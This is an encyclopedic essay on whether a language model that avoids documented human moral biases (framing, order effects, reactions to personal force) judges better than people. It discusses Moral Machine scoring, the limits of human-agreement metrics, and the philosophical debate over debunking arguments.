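# Freedom from human moral biases as a standard for judging machine moral judgment

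## What it means to call a moral response biased

Freedom from human moral biases is one proposed standard for judging how well language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions. The more common standard is agreement with people. Researchers compare a model's answers with those of human respondents and score the model higher the closer its answers are to theirs. But psychologists have documented patterns in human moral judgment that look like mistakes. For example, people's verdicts shift with the wording of a question or the order in which they see two cases. If these are mistakes, a model that avoids them gets a lower score for judging better than the respondents. Whether it is judging better depends on what counts as a mistake in moral judgment. There are at least three accounts of this, and the word "bias" is used for all of them.

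### Scoring a model against people

The human reference standard is the set of human answers that researchers use to score a model's moral judgments. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compared the models' judgments with some reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' answers to experts'. Only 28 checked whether a model's verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

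The practice has shaped the field's vocabulary. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a system they had trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. They reported that it predicted the "correct" judgment, meaning the one that matched the crowd's, for 92.8% of examples it had not seen.

A current example of the arithmetic starts from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios vary nine factors: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or not, and whether the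 car must swerve or stay on course to spare them. For each factor, the researchers computed how much the chance of being spared changes when only that factor changes, averaged over all the others. For age the figure is 0.49, meaning that a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The nine figures make up the human profile.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put between 5,000 and 10,000 scenarios of this kind to each of 75 model configurations (a configuration is a particular model, at a particular size, with extended reasoning switched on or off). He computed the same nine numbers for each configuration and measured its straight-line distance from people:

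$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's number for factor $i$ and $h_i$ is the human one. A smaller $D$ is a better score. $D$ fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Ten times as many parameters cut the distance by about 21%. Size accounts for only about half of the variation, and the sizes of commercial models are estimates. Takemoto acknowledges that in this kind of task "correctness is defined by alignment with human preferences", that the respondents were mostly from Western countries, and that their profile is not a universal moral standard.

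Such a score rewards a model for matching the human profile, which includes a strong preference for sparing the young and weaker ones for sparing women, the fit and people of high status. Awad and colleagues point out that the preference about age conflicts with the rules that a German government commission proposed for automated driving in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by personal features. Suppose a model obeyed the German rule on age and copied people exactly on the other eight factors. Based on the published human figure, its distance from the human profile would be 0.49, and a model that also copied people on age would score better. The profile also includes a preference for letting the car kill by staying on course rather than by swerving, which some psychologists count as a bias, and a model without that preference scores worse too.

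The distance $D$ also does not distinguish between holding a different preference from people and holding the same preference more strongly. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) found that earlier models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. $D$ counts this extra strength as a departure from people, in the same units as a reversed preference.

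### Why agreement cannot reveal better judgment

The general difficulty is easiest to see outside morality. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Nobody would call it good at mathematics, because it would reproduce people's errors, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

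Suppose that people answer 100 yes/no moral questions and get 20 of them wrong, and that each judge is scored by how many of its answers match theirs. Judge A is right on all 100 questions, so it agrees with people on the 80 they got right and scores 80. Judge B makes the same 20 errors as people and also gets wrong 20 questions that people answered correctly. It agrees with people on the 20 shared errors and on 60 correct answers, so it also scores 80, though it is right on only 60 questions. A third judge that repeats every human answer scores 100 and ranks above A, despite being right on only 80.

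Let $b$ be the share of the 20 human errors on which a judge gives the right answer. Every answer that corrects people adds to accuracy and subtracts from agreement, so that

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{agreement} + 40b - 20$$

For A, $b$ is 1 and accuracy is 100, while for B, $b$ is 0 and accuracy is 60. An agreement score of 80 is consistent with anything between these two cases and contains no information about $b$.

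Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, studied this gap for machine classifiers. They distinguish a model's agreement with human labels from its "oracle accuracy", which is its agreement with correct labels that nobody can observe. They prove that agreement is a lower limit on accuracy if, on the items that people get wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For yes/no questions, this means $b$ must be above one half. Judge A meets this condition but Judge B does not, so B's accuracy can fall below its agreement score.

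The same paper also offers a way to certify that a model is more accurate than the average human annotator without knowing the correct labels. The square root of the annotators' average rate of agreement with each other gives a ceiling on their average accuracy. If the model's agreement with the pooled human answers exceeds that ceiling, and the assumptions hold, the model is better than the average annotator. This method works best when people's errors are scattered, but a moral bias leads people to make the same errors. If everyone in the example makes the same 20 mistakes, annotators agree with each other on all 100 questions, and the ceiling on their accuracy is 100%. Judge A has an agreement score of 80, so it is not certified, even though it is right on 20 more questions than they are.

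The example assumes that people got 20 questions wrong, but for real moral questions somebody has to establish that. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that anyone can, outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems. The example therefore shows only that if people share errors, agreement will not show which model avoids them. It leaves open whether there are shared errors and how one would recognize them.

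### The patterns in dispute

The candidate biases come from psychology. An order effect occurs when a person's judgment of a case depends on which other case they saw first. A framing effect occurs when a change in wording alters a person's judgment even though the facts stay the same, as when a treatment sounds better described in terms of survivors than in terms of deaths. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, though philosophers dispute whether this is an error. Scope insensitivity occurs when the value a person places on a benefit or harm rises much less than in proportion to the number affected, as when a donor would give £10 to save a thousand birds but only £11 to save a hundred thousand. In-group favoritism means giving more weight to members of one's own group than to outsiders.

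The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* defines a cognitive bias as a regular flaw in people's thinking about some subject, in which a feature sways their judgment although it should not. An experiment can establish that a feature influences people's answers, but the claim that it should not needs another source. There are three possible sources.

### Three meanings of "bias"

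The least demanding is consistency. A person is biased in this sense if she gives different answers to equivalent questions. The standard example is a choice between two programs against a disease that threatens 600 people: one saves 200 for certain, the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Readers of that version prefer the certain option by about three to one. Readers of a version that describes the same outcomes as deaths prefer the gamble by about the same margin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the natural conclusion, that at least one of the two responses must be mistaken, though the experiment does not tell us which. (Someone who finds the two programs exactly equal in merit could choose either without error, and the expected number of deaths is in fact the same. The conclusion needs people to have meant their preference.)

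Calling this a bias requires no moral theory beyond accepting that the two questions are equivalent. Invariance tests look for this sort of bias by changing only the morally irrelevant features of a case and checking whether the verdict stays the same. But a judge can easily pass these tests without judging well, for example by letting everyone die however the case is worded.

"Bias" can also mean departure from a moral standard. A hospital administrator who always gives the last bed to a company director rather than to an equally sick cleaner is biased in this sense, because social status should not decide who gets treatment. He makes the same choice whatever order the cases arrive in and however his staff describe them, so no test of consistency would detect the bias. People usually mean this kind of bias when they call a decision biased. It is also the hardest charge to defend, because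 the accuser has to argue for the standard, and anyone who rejects the standard will reject the charge.

In the remaining sense, a response is biased when it departs from what the person judging accepts on reflection. A teacher's marking is biased in this sense if she discovers that she has been giving higher marks to pupils from her own village and says at once that this should not have counted. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of such reflection reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit. As Jiang and colleagues summarize it, the process sometimes leads people to change the theory to suit common sense and sometimes to reject widely held beliefs. A crowd's first answers can therefore be biased by the standards its own members would accept on reflection.

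The human preferences recorded by the Moral Machine seem to result in large part from a question that left no room for equality. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked one group of respondents to choose between killing men and killing women, and 87.7% chose to save the women. When another group was also given the option to treat both equally, 97.9% took it. This does not quite show reflective disavowal, a stronger finding in which people reject their own response once they see what produced it, because different people answered the two versions and no one reconsidered and rejected an earlier answer.

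A pattern can be a bias in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a woman thinks it worse to kill one person than to let one die. She gives the same answer however the cases are worded or ordered, so she is consistent. She has read the arguments against her view and still holds it, so she does not depart from what she accepts on reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether she departs from a correct moral standard. Those who judge acts only by their results will say that she does, and those who think doing harm is worse than allowing it will say that she does not. Someone subject to a framing effect, who answers the disease question one way when it mentions lives saved and another way when it mentions deaths, is inconsistent, but one of her answers may be what the correct standard requires. A thoroughgoing racist may be consistent in his contempt and comfortable with it on reflection,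 in which case it is a bias only in the sense that it departs from a correct moral standard.

So an argument that establishes inconsistency and concludes that people fall short of a moral standard has changed the subject halfway through.

### The bias-freedom standard and its rivals

The bias-freedom standard is the claim that a model judges better than people where it departs from a moral bias that psychologists have documented in people. The standard is limited to documented biases because departing from human judgment is not a merit in itself. Two judges could each depart from people's answers on 20 questions, with one correcting a human error every time and the other making a new error every time.

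Supporters of the standard rely on a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses support if it was caused by, for instance, a morally irrelevant factor. Some critics answer that calling a factor morally irrelevant is already a moral judgment, which psychology cannot supply. Others accept that the patterns are errors but deny that removing one must help, since two errors can offset each other. A more cautious position is to require only consistency, without settling which moral standard is correct. Snoswell and colleagues are close to this position, though they also want a model's verdicts to stay within reasonable bounds, its reasons to be adequate and its mistakes to be reasonable. On another view, a response counts as a bias when people disavow it on reflection.

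One defense of the human reference standard concerns public acceptance more than accuracy. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on what self-driving cars should do, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to use the cars. That is a good reason to find out what people think, but people could still be wrong, and the researchers themselves say that policymakers need not follow the public on whom the cars should spare.

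## The argument that a judge without human biases judges better

If people's moral verdicts sometimes depend on things that should not matter, a judge whose verdicts do not depend on them seems to have an advantage. The bias-freedom standard rests on this idea, which philosophers and psychologists first worked out in a debate about human beings. The psychologist Joshua Greene, a central figure in that debate, argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014) that the science of how people make moral judgments has consequences for ethics. In his simplest example, as Lott (2016) reports it in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, research shows that juries in death-penalty trials are sensitive to race. They ought not to be, so they sometimes make bad decisions.

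Put a second judge beside the jury, one whose verdicts do not vary with race, and the argument takes this general form:

1. In some class of cases, a factor F drives people's verdicts.
2. F is morally irrelevant in those cases.
3. A verdict that depends on a morally irrelevant factor lacks support.
4. Another judge's verdicts on those cases do not depend on F.
5. So, other things being equal, the other judge judges those cases better.

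Steps 1 and 4 are empirical claims that experiments can test. Step 2 is a moral claim. Step 3 is a principle about evidence that also holds outside ethics. If a bathroom scale gives a higher reading whenever the light is on, its readings are poor evidence of anyone's weight, even if some are right.

The argument also has a consequence for accuracy. If race is irrelevant, two trials that differ only in the defendant's race have the same right verdict. Suppose a judge answers 100 such pairs of yes/no questions and changes its answer within 30 of the pairs. In each of those 30 pairs one answer must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong. If $r$ is the flip rate, here the share of pairs in which the verdict changes, then

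$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

This judge can be right at most 85% of the time, a limit that does not apply to a judge that never changes its answer within a pair.

### Singer and the footbridge

Hardly anyone disputes that race is irrelevant to a criminal sentence. The argument becomes controversial when applied to a factor that many people think does matter. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, applied it to two cases that philosophers had puzzled over for decades. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should. In the second, you are on a footbridge next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Most people say you should not, although both choices kill one person to save five.

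Many philosophers assumed that both reactions were correct and looked for a principle to justify them. One possible principle is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to save the others, while throwing the switch does not. But suppose the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Singer reports that most people still think it right to throw the switch, even though doing so now uses the man as a means.

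Singer proposed giving up the search. He relied on brain-imaging experiments in which Greene and his colleagues compared "personal" harms, such as pushing someone, with "impersonal" ones, such as throwing a switch. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people judged the personal harms. The minority who approved of personal harms that saved more lives took longer to answer, which suggests that they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer's explanation was evolutionary. For most of our history people could only attack each other at close range, by hitting, strangling or clubbing, so we inherited a strong reaction against such violence and no comparable reaction against throwing a switch. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only became possible in the last two hundred years.

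Singer called the imaging results preliminary and acknowledged that they could not prove any moral view right or wrong without further moral argument. So he saw that step 2 needs its own defense. His defense is weaker than it looks, because people on the footbridge are reacting to something about the act, not to the age of the method. Greene later revised the distinction between personal and impersonal harms, and his newer experiments pointed to "personal force", which is roughly force that the agent's own muscles deliver to the victim. In Lott's summary of the later account, the two factors that matter are whether the agent uses personal force and whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect.

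Step 2 is easy to accept for personal force. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that when people recognize that force influenced their judgments, they often reject it as morally irrelevant. But ethicists have long treated the distinction between means and side effects as morally relevant. A machine that ignores force but weighs that distinction avoids an influence that few would defend, whereas one that ignores both improves on people only if those ethicists are wrong.

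Singer also considered the objection that his own view rests on an intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He replied that this intuition does not seem to come from our evolutionary past, because natural selection gives us little reason to care about strangers merely as members of our species. He thought it might be a rational intuition, and compared it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. But if evolution did not produce a belief, that removes one reason to distrust it without giving us a reason to believe it. Singer described separating the judgments that have a rational basis from those we owe to evolution and culture as "a large and difficult task".

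### Greene's two routes from psychology to ethics

In the jury example, psychology only helps us notice that we are breaking a rule we already accept. Greene wanted to show that psychology can challenge the rules themselves, and he described two ways it might.

Greene calls one of them the direct route, and his example is incest between consenting adults. Joe and Jane, separated in childhood, meet later, fall in love, and take precautions against having a child with a genetic disease. Many people feel that this is wrong. Greene concludes that we ought not to condemn the couple if this feeling evolved to prevent birth defects, birth defects are not an issue here, and we have no other reason to condemn them.

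The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of birth control, and come to no harm. As Singer describes the results, most people condemned the pair, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, withdrew them, and ended up saying that they just knew it was wrong. Lott objects that the evolutionary origin of our feelings makes no difference to whether we should condemn the pair. A good reason to condemn them remains good wherever our feelings came from, and if there is no good reason, that is enough to stop condemning them. But this overlooks people who treat the feeling itself as evidence. Someone with only the feeling to go on loses her only evidence if she learns that the feeling would have arisen whether or not anything was wrong.

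The indirect route depends on Greene's dual-process account of moral judgment. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough, and a manual mode, which is slower and more flexible. In moral judgment, the automatic settings are emotional gut reactions and the manual mode is conscious reasoning. Greene holds that gut reactions mainly support judgments characteristic of deontology, the view that rights and duties limit what we may do to bring about good results. Conscious reasoning mainly supports judgments characteristic of consequentialism, the view that results are what count.

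Greene adds the No Cognitive Miracles Principle to this empirical claim. Under this principle, automatic reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them, whether through our own experience, our culture's or our ancestors'. It would be a miracle if our gut reactions were reliable on a problem without enough of this experience behind them, so we should rely more on reasoning there. Greene thinks a problem is likely to be unfamiliar in this sense if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about it without appearing to disagree about the facts. He thinks the trolley cases are unfamiliar, and concludes that we should distrust the reaction against pushing.

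Both the principle and its application are open to question. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The criticism matters because we cannot say when to distrust a reaction unless we can tell which problems are unfamiliar. The philosopher Peter Railton has defended a more favorable view of intuition, arguing that it can be flexible and reflect a lifetime of experience. Greene (2017) grants that sophisticated learning may lie behind our intuitions, but replies that such learning goes wrong when the experience or training it draws on is bad.

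Greene draws a corollary that comes close to the bias-freedom standard: in some cases, people who lack normal emotional responses may decide better than those who have them. Lacking emotions is not enough to put a language model in the same position, because Greene's principle concerns lack of experience. A model learns to answer moral questions largely from what people have written. If nobody has had enough experience with a problem, the writing will lack that experience too, and the principle would give us a reason to distrust the model's first answer as well as our own.

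### Rules that outlive their purpose

Another version of the argument relies on heuristics rather than on a contrast between emotion and reason. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as guessing that the largest of several objects is the heaviest. The guess is usually right but predictably goes wrong when a small object is dense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that simple moral rules such as "do no harm" may be heuristics, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Moral heuristics* (2005) as arguing that much of ordinary moral judgment works this way.

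The psychologist Jonathan Baron had made a related argument in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994). He pointed out that people prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts, keep the status quo when they would otherwise judge an alternative better, and ignore deterrence when deciding on punishments. He argued that people do this because they learn rules in situations where following them has good results, then apply them in situations where it does not. For example, punishing thieves usually discourages theft, but someone who has learned that thieves should be punished may still want a thief punished when nobody will hear of it and the thief is too ill to steal again.

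Baron considers this a mistake because the punishment achieves nothing. Someone who believes that thieves deserve punishment will say that deterrence was never the purpose. Baron's explanation helps show how a rule could misfire, but whether it has misfired depends on what the rule is for, and he measures that by consequences. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, uses heuristics to defend utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, against the common objection that it clashes with our moral intuitions. But if we identify the faulty intuitions by their bad consequences, we cannot then use their faultiness as independent support for judging by consequences.

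### Kelly's narrower argument about disgust

In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, Kelly avoids this circle by arguing from two premises that leave out moral theories. The first is that if a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgments it influences, we should discount its contribution and be suspicious of those judgments. The second is that disgust is such a mechanism. He concludes that we should give no weight to our disgust at a practice when we ask whether it is wrong.

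The argument is mostly about what is wrong with disgust. On Kelly's account, disgust combines a mechanism that evolved to protect us from poisonous food with another that evolved to protect us from infection. Both err on the side of caution, since refusing a safe meal usually does less harm than eating a dangerous one. Disgust later evolved to reinforce social norms and group boundaries as well, but it kept its old properties. Its sensitivity to contamination, which is useful around a sick person, produces fears of moral taint around someone who has broken a norm or merely belongs to another group. Disgust can also make it easier to dehumanize people, and its triggers vary between cultures.

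Kelly accepts that some judgments that come with disgust are justified, but by something other than the disgust. He imagines a person whose disgust is so well tuned that she feels it toward all wrong acts and no others. Even then, her judgments would be justified by whatever standard we used when we called her well tuned.

He also does not think that an evolutionary origin by itself discredits a judgment, since many of the mechanisms behind moral judgment have one. The case against disgust depends on its details, and he doubts that there is a general test for when a mechanism is "problematic". This makes his argument the most convincing of the group but the least useful for evaluating a machine's moral judgment as a whole. If disgust drives people's verdicts on, say, nipple piercing, and nothing similar drives a model's, his argument would support a claim that the model judges better on that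 subject, but we would need a separate argument for every other suspected bias.

### From human judges to machines

Philosophers have long called an idealized unbiased judge the ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that would act as a modified ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would work from the user's own principles. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had proposed a similar aid in *Moral Enhancement and Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg wanted to model people's moral judgments, using the allocation of donated kidneys as their example, while correcting for errors caused by ignorance, confusion and partiality.

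In these proposals, the moral premise clearly comes from the people whose judgment the system is meant to improve. If a doctor believes that a patient's wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but her choices favor the wealthy anyway, a system that points this out is correcting her by her own standard. But the system can be no better than the standard it starts from, so it would help a doctor who believes on reflection that the wealthy should come first to favor them more consistently.

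*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) makes a more ambitious claim about superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at the tasks humans can do. Lu expects that such a system could remove framing effects, anchoring (the pull of an initial number or suggestion on a later judgment) and status quo bias from its moral reasoning by continually adjusting itself against large bodies of data, including results from moral psychology experiments. Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions, because Lu counts moral reasoning among the tasks in question, so a system that was worse at it than people would not be a superintelligence.

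The proposed method also leaves a gap because, as with the two disease programs, an experiment on framing can show that people's answers conflict, but not which answer is right. A system could use such data to make its own answers consistent, but it would need something else to choose between the conflicting answers. Lu elsewhere compares moral machines with AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players with moves that professionals then studied. The comparison is meant to show when we should credit a machine with insight of its own. But when AlphaGo departed from human practice, the result of the game showed whether the departure was an improvement. Ethics has no comparable result, and the debunking argument is an attempt to identify better judgments without one.

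Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, arguing that they predict the next word and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, takes nearly the opposite view in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He calls the models' moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He says a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a model has learned from much of the internet. Such broad knowledge would address ignorance, but a model could absorb people's biases from the same texts.

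The evidence in the article does not fill this gap. In one experiment, students, ethics experts and people recruited online found no significant difference in value between advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the newspaper column in the title. In another, 900 online evaluators rated advice from GPT-4o, a successor, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in the article that crowd workers reading quickly may be less reliable than a columnist who has thought hard about his answer. The results are also a problematic basis for defending the bias-freedom standard because the evaluators were human, and if they shared a bias, they would tend to prefer advice with the same bias.

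### A weak and a strong version

Supporters of the bias-freedom standard may hold a weak or a strong version of it. On the weak version, freedom from a documented bias is one mark of better judgment, to be weighed with others. On the strong version, being free of the documented human biases is enough to make a judge better than people are. The five-step argument supports only the weak version, since its conclusion holds "other things being equal".

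The people in this debate who know the psychology best have not claimed more. Greene (2013) said in a talk that good moral judgment in the real world needs both automatic settings and manual mode. Singer describes patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain who can reason normally but do not react to scenes of death and injury as most people do. They break ordinary moral and social rules more often than other people. Two who suffered the damage early in life lied, stole and acted violently, without remorse. Someone who behaves badly might still judge moral questions soundly, but these cases make it hard to believe that losing an emotional reaction is enough to make someone a good judge.

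A judge that is free of the bias can also be much worse than one that has it, which counts against the strong version. Suppose the judge who changed its answer within 30 of 100 pairs was right on both cases in each of the other 70. It gave 170 right answers out of 200, including one in each of the 30 pairs. A second judge never changes its answer within a pair but is wrong about both cases in 40 pairs, so it gave only 120 right answers.

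The five steps don't establish even the weak version. Suppose the first judge stops responding to the irrelevant factor and changes nothing about the other 70 pairs. In each of the 30 pairs where its answers used to differ, it gives the same answer to both cases. Its total of right answers rises from 170 to 200 if that answer is always right and falls to 140 if it is always wrong. The judge improves only if it gives the right answer in more than half of those pairs, which depends on the other considerations that guide it.

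## The objection that debunking needs moral premises of its own

No experiment can establish the premise that a factor is morally irrelevant, so several philosophers conclude that debunking arguments achieve much less than they seem to. Personal force in the footbridge case is a good test of their objections because both sides have discussed it at length.

The usual comparison between pushing the stranger and throwing the switch is a poor test of how force affects moral judgment, since the two acts also differ in whether the victim's death is a means to saving the five. A better comparison is between pushing the stranger and opening a trapdoor under him from a distance, since he falls and stops the trolley either way. Suppose a respondent condemns the push but approves of opening the trapdoor, while a language model gives the same verdict on both. Does the model judge the two cases better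 than she does?

### What the psychology adds

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that Greene and Singer have only two ways to draw ethical conclusions from brain research. They can infer from the kind of process behind a moral reaction that the reaction is unreliable, or they can say that it responds to something morally irrelevant.

Berker thinks every version of the inference from process is bad. If the complaint is that the reaction is emotional, a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of noticing what matters. If the complaint is that it evolved, so did our capacity for mathematics and science. If the complaint is that it is a crude mental shortcut, we need to know the right answers before we can call it crude. Psychologists who study errors in probability know the right answers, but in ethics people disagree about what they are.

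The appeal to irrelevant factors is better, but Berker points out that it doesn't depend on the brain data. The argument would be just as plausible if we deleted the word "emotional" from its premises or learned that a single mental faculty produces all our moral judgments. He also imagines finding that a brain area active whenever people commit a certain logical fallacy is also active when they judge infanticide to be wrong. That finding shouldn't make anyone more tolerant of infanticide unless there is some connection between the content of the two thoughts.

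Some of the data are also weaker than they first appeared. Singer relied on the finding that people who approved of personal harms took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved. But the scenarios included pushing a hated boss off a building, which almost everyone rejected quickly. When Greene and his colleagues left out such cases, they found no reliable difference. Berker also questions the later experiment that identified personal force. Respondents who would not assume that killing the man was certain to save the five were much more likely to condemn killing him. Doubt that a sacrifice will work is a good reason to oppose it, so some of these people may have been responding to that doubt rather than to personal force.

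Berker's main objection is much less damaging to experiments that only record people's verdicts. Researchers still have to find out which feature of a case changes the answers, and introspection is a poor guide to that. Berker allows that brain research can offer hints about where to look. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, accept that every debunking argument of this kind needs a moral premise. They think such an argument can succeed if its moral premise is more plausible than the beliefs the argument targets.

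The respondent's pair of verdicts does badly on this test. Berker says no reasonable philosopher would claim that it matters morally whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance. He denies that deontologists' judgments rest on such a crude distinction. His objection therefore defends the view that we may not use the stranger to stop the trolley, but it does not support someone who condemns pushing the stranger and approves of dropping him through a trapdoor.

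### Lott on reasons and causes

Lott's objection to the incest example is that a good reason remains good whatever caused the judgment. He makes the same objection to Greene's indirect route, where the dispute is about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harm is harder to justify when it is intended than when it is a side effect. Greene holds that this doctrine only summarizes people's gut reactions. Lott agrees that the doctrine would justify nothing if it were only a summary, but says we can see that without any psychology.

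Philosophers have defended the doctrine in other ways. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats him as material for a plan, which violates the ideal that equals involve each other only in purposes they can share. Ralph Wedgwood argued that agents are more deeply involved in the effects they intend than in those they merely foresee, so the reasons against causing intended harms are stronger. Lott says that the origin of our reactions does not matter if a defense of this kind succeeds, and that if all such defenses fail, we should already be suspicious of the doctrine.

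This reasoning overlooks defenses that are only partly convincing, as most defenses in ethics are. A person who finds Quinn's argument suggestive but incomplete may also rely on her strong sense that pushing the stranger would be wrong. It then matters whether she is reacting to the use of a person or to the physical contact, because only the first reaction supports Quinn's conclusion.

Neither defense helps the respondent, because she would intend the stranger's fall and use him as a means in both cases. To justify her verdicts, she would need a separate reason to think muscular force makes killing worse, and Lott does not offer one. He accepts that psychology can reveal the influence of factors that people themselves consider irrelevant, and gives personal force as his example.

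### Rini's regress

In *Debunking debunking* (2016), Regina Rini makes the more radical argument that we cannot say a psychological process fails to track moral truth without making moral judgments of our own. Those judgments have psychological causes too. If we have to show that these causes are reliable, we need further moral judgments, and the checking never ends.

Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, examines the regress using an order effect. Researchers found that people's verdicts on the looping-track case depended on whether they read it first or after another trolley case. To call these verdicts unreliable, a debunker needs the premise that the right verdict does not depend on reading order. Rini thinks we generalize this premise from particular moral judgments, such as our judgment that an act can't be wrong when we read about it first and permissible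 when we read about it second. But if our verdicts on the looping-track case are unreliable, similar judgments may be too, including those behind the premise.

Rini compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognize spiders. The tester seems to need to know which objects are spiders. Yeo answers with a version in which the tester doesn't know. One box contains a spider and another a ball of dust, and only the cat can see inside. If the contents never change places and the cat pounces on each box about half the time, it is bad at recognizing spiders, whichever box holds the spider. The same reasoning supports the accuracy ceiling for a judge that changes its answer within pairs. We need to know only that the right verdict is the same for both versions, not which verdict it is.

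Yeo thinks that understanding what morality is is enough to know that moral truth doesn't change with the order in which cases are read. Rini disagrees, because some pairs of "if" statements seem true together in one order but not in the other, and moral truths might conceivably behave the same way. Yeo replies that these examples may show only that our judgments depend on order, which seems right. He adds that when a moral verdict changes with reading order, we reject it outright instead of counting it as evidence that moral truth changes too.

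Even a debunker who has to start from particular moral judgments can choose ones that experiments have cleared of the fault in question. Yeo cites a study in which verdicts on pushing the stranger did not change with the order of the cases. He thinks it would be unreasonable to demand judgments free of every possible fault, since nobody demands this of other arguments. (The same verdicts may still depend on personal force, so clearing a judgment of one bias does not clear it of the others.)

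Yeo also argues that a regress would only weaken a debunking argument. Suppose our support for the irrelevance premise rises by $x$. Let $D$ be the fraction of this rise that turns into doubt about the target verdicts, $S$ the fraction of that doubt that spreads to the judgments behind the premise, and $B$ the fraction that then returns to the premise itself. After one trip around the loop, the net gain in support is

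$$x(1 - DSB)$$

If $D$ is 0.8 and $S$ and $B$ are both 0.5, the premise loses a fifth of what it gained. It loses all of it only if all three fractions equal 1. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula shows that the regress is most serious when the premise rests on judgments similar to those being debunked. The premise that force is irrelevant is more vulnerable to the regress than the premise about reading order because, like the footbridge verdicts, it concerns ways of killing people.

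Another reply is that the evaluation need not be moral. Butterfill, in the lecture *Theoretical Objections to Greene's Argument*, starts from the claim that fast mental processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. We already trust our physical intuitions about everyday objects but not about unfamiliar ones. Butterfill argues that philosophers rely on fast processes when they use moral premises they have not inferred from anything else, and that the scenarios and principles they discuss involve unfamiliar situations. He concludes that they cannot use such premises about particular scenarios, or debatable principles, in arguments that aim at knowledge.

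This argument avoids Rini's regress, because a claim about the reliability of fast thinking is not a moral claim. But it does little to support the bias-freedom standard. If it works, it counts against the respondent's approval of the trapdoor as well as her condemnation of the push. It also does not show that force is irrelevant, and if that principle is debatable, the argument excludes it too. Butterfill denies that his position is unacceptably skeptical, but anyone who claims that the model judges better than the respondent still needs a moral premise.

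### When general principles already come first

In *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, Königs (2020) argues that the significance of discovering an irrelevant influence depends on how we rank intuitions about particular cases against general ones. An example of the first is the intuition that it would be wrong to push this man, and an example of the second is the intuition that the use of muscle makes no moral difference.

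If intuitions about cases always take priority over general ones, a general claim that force is irrelevant can never overturn the verdict on pushing, and the debunking argument fails. Königs thinks the argument makes no difference if general intuitions always take priority. A deontologist who already gives priority to a general principle against using people has little reason to worry that something irrelevant influenced her reaction to the footbridge case. The experiments can therefore affect her theory only if neither kind of intuition always takes priority.

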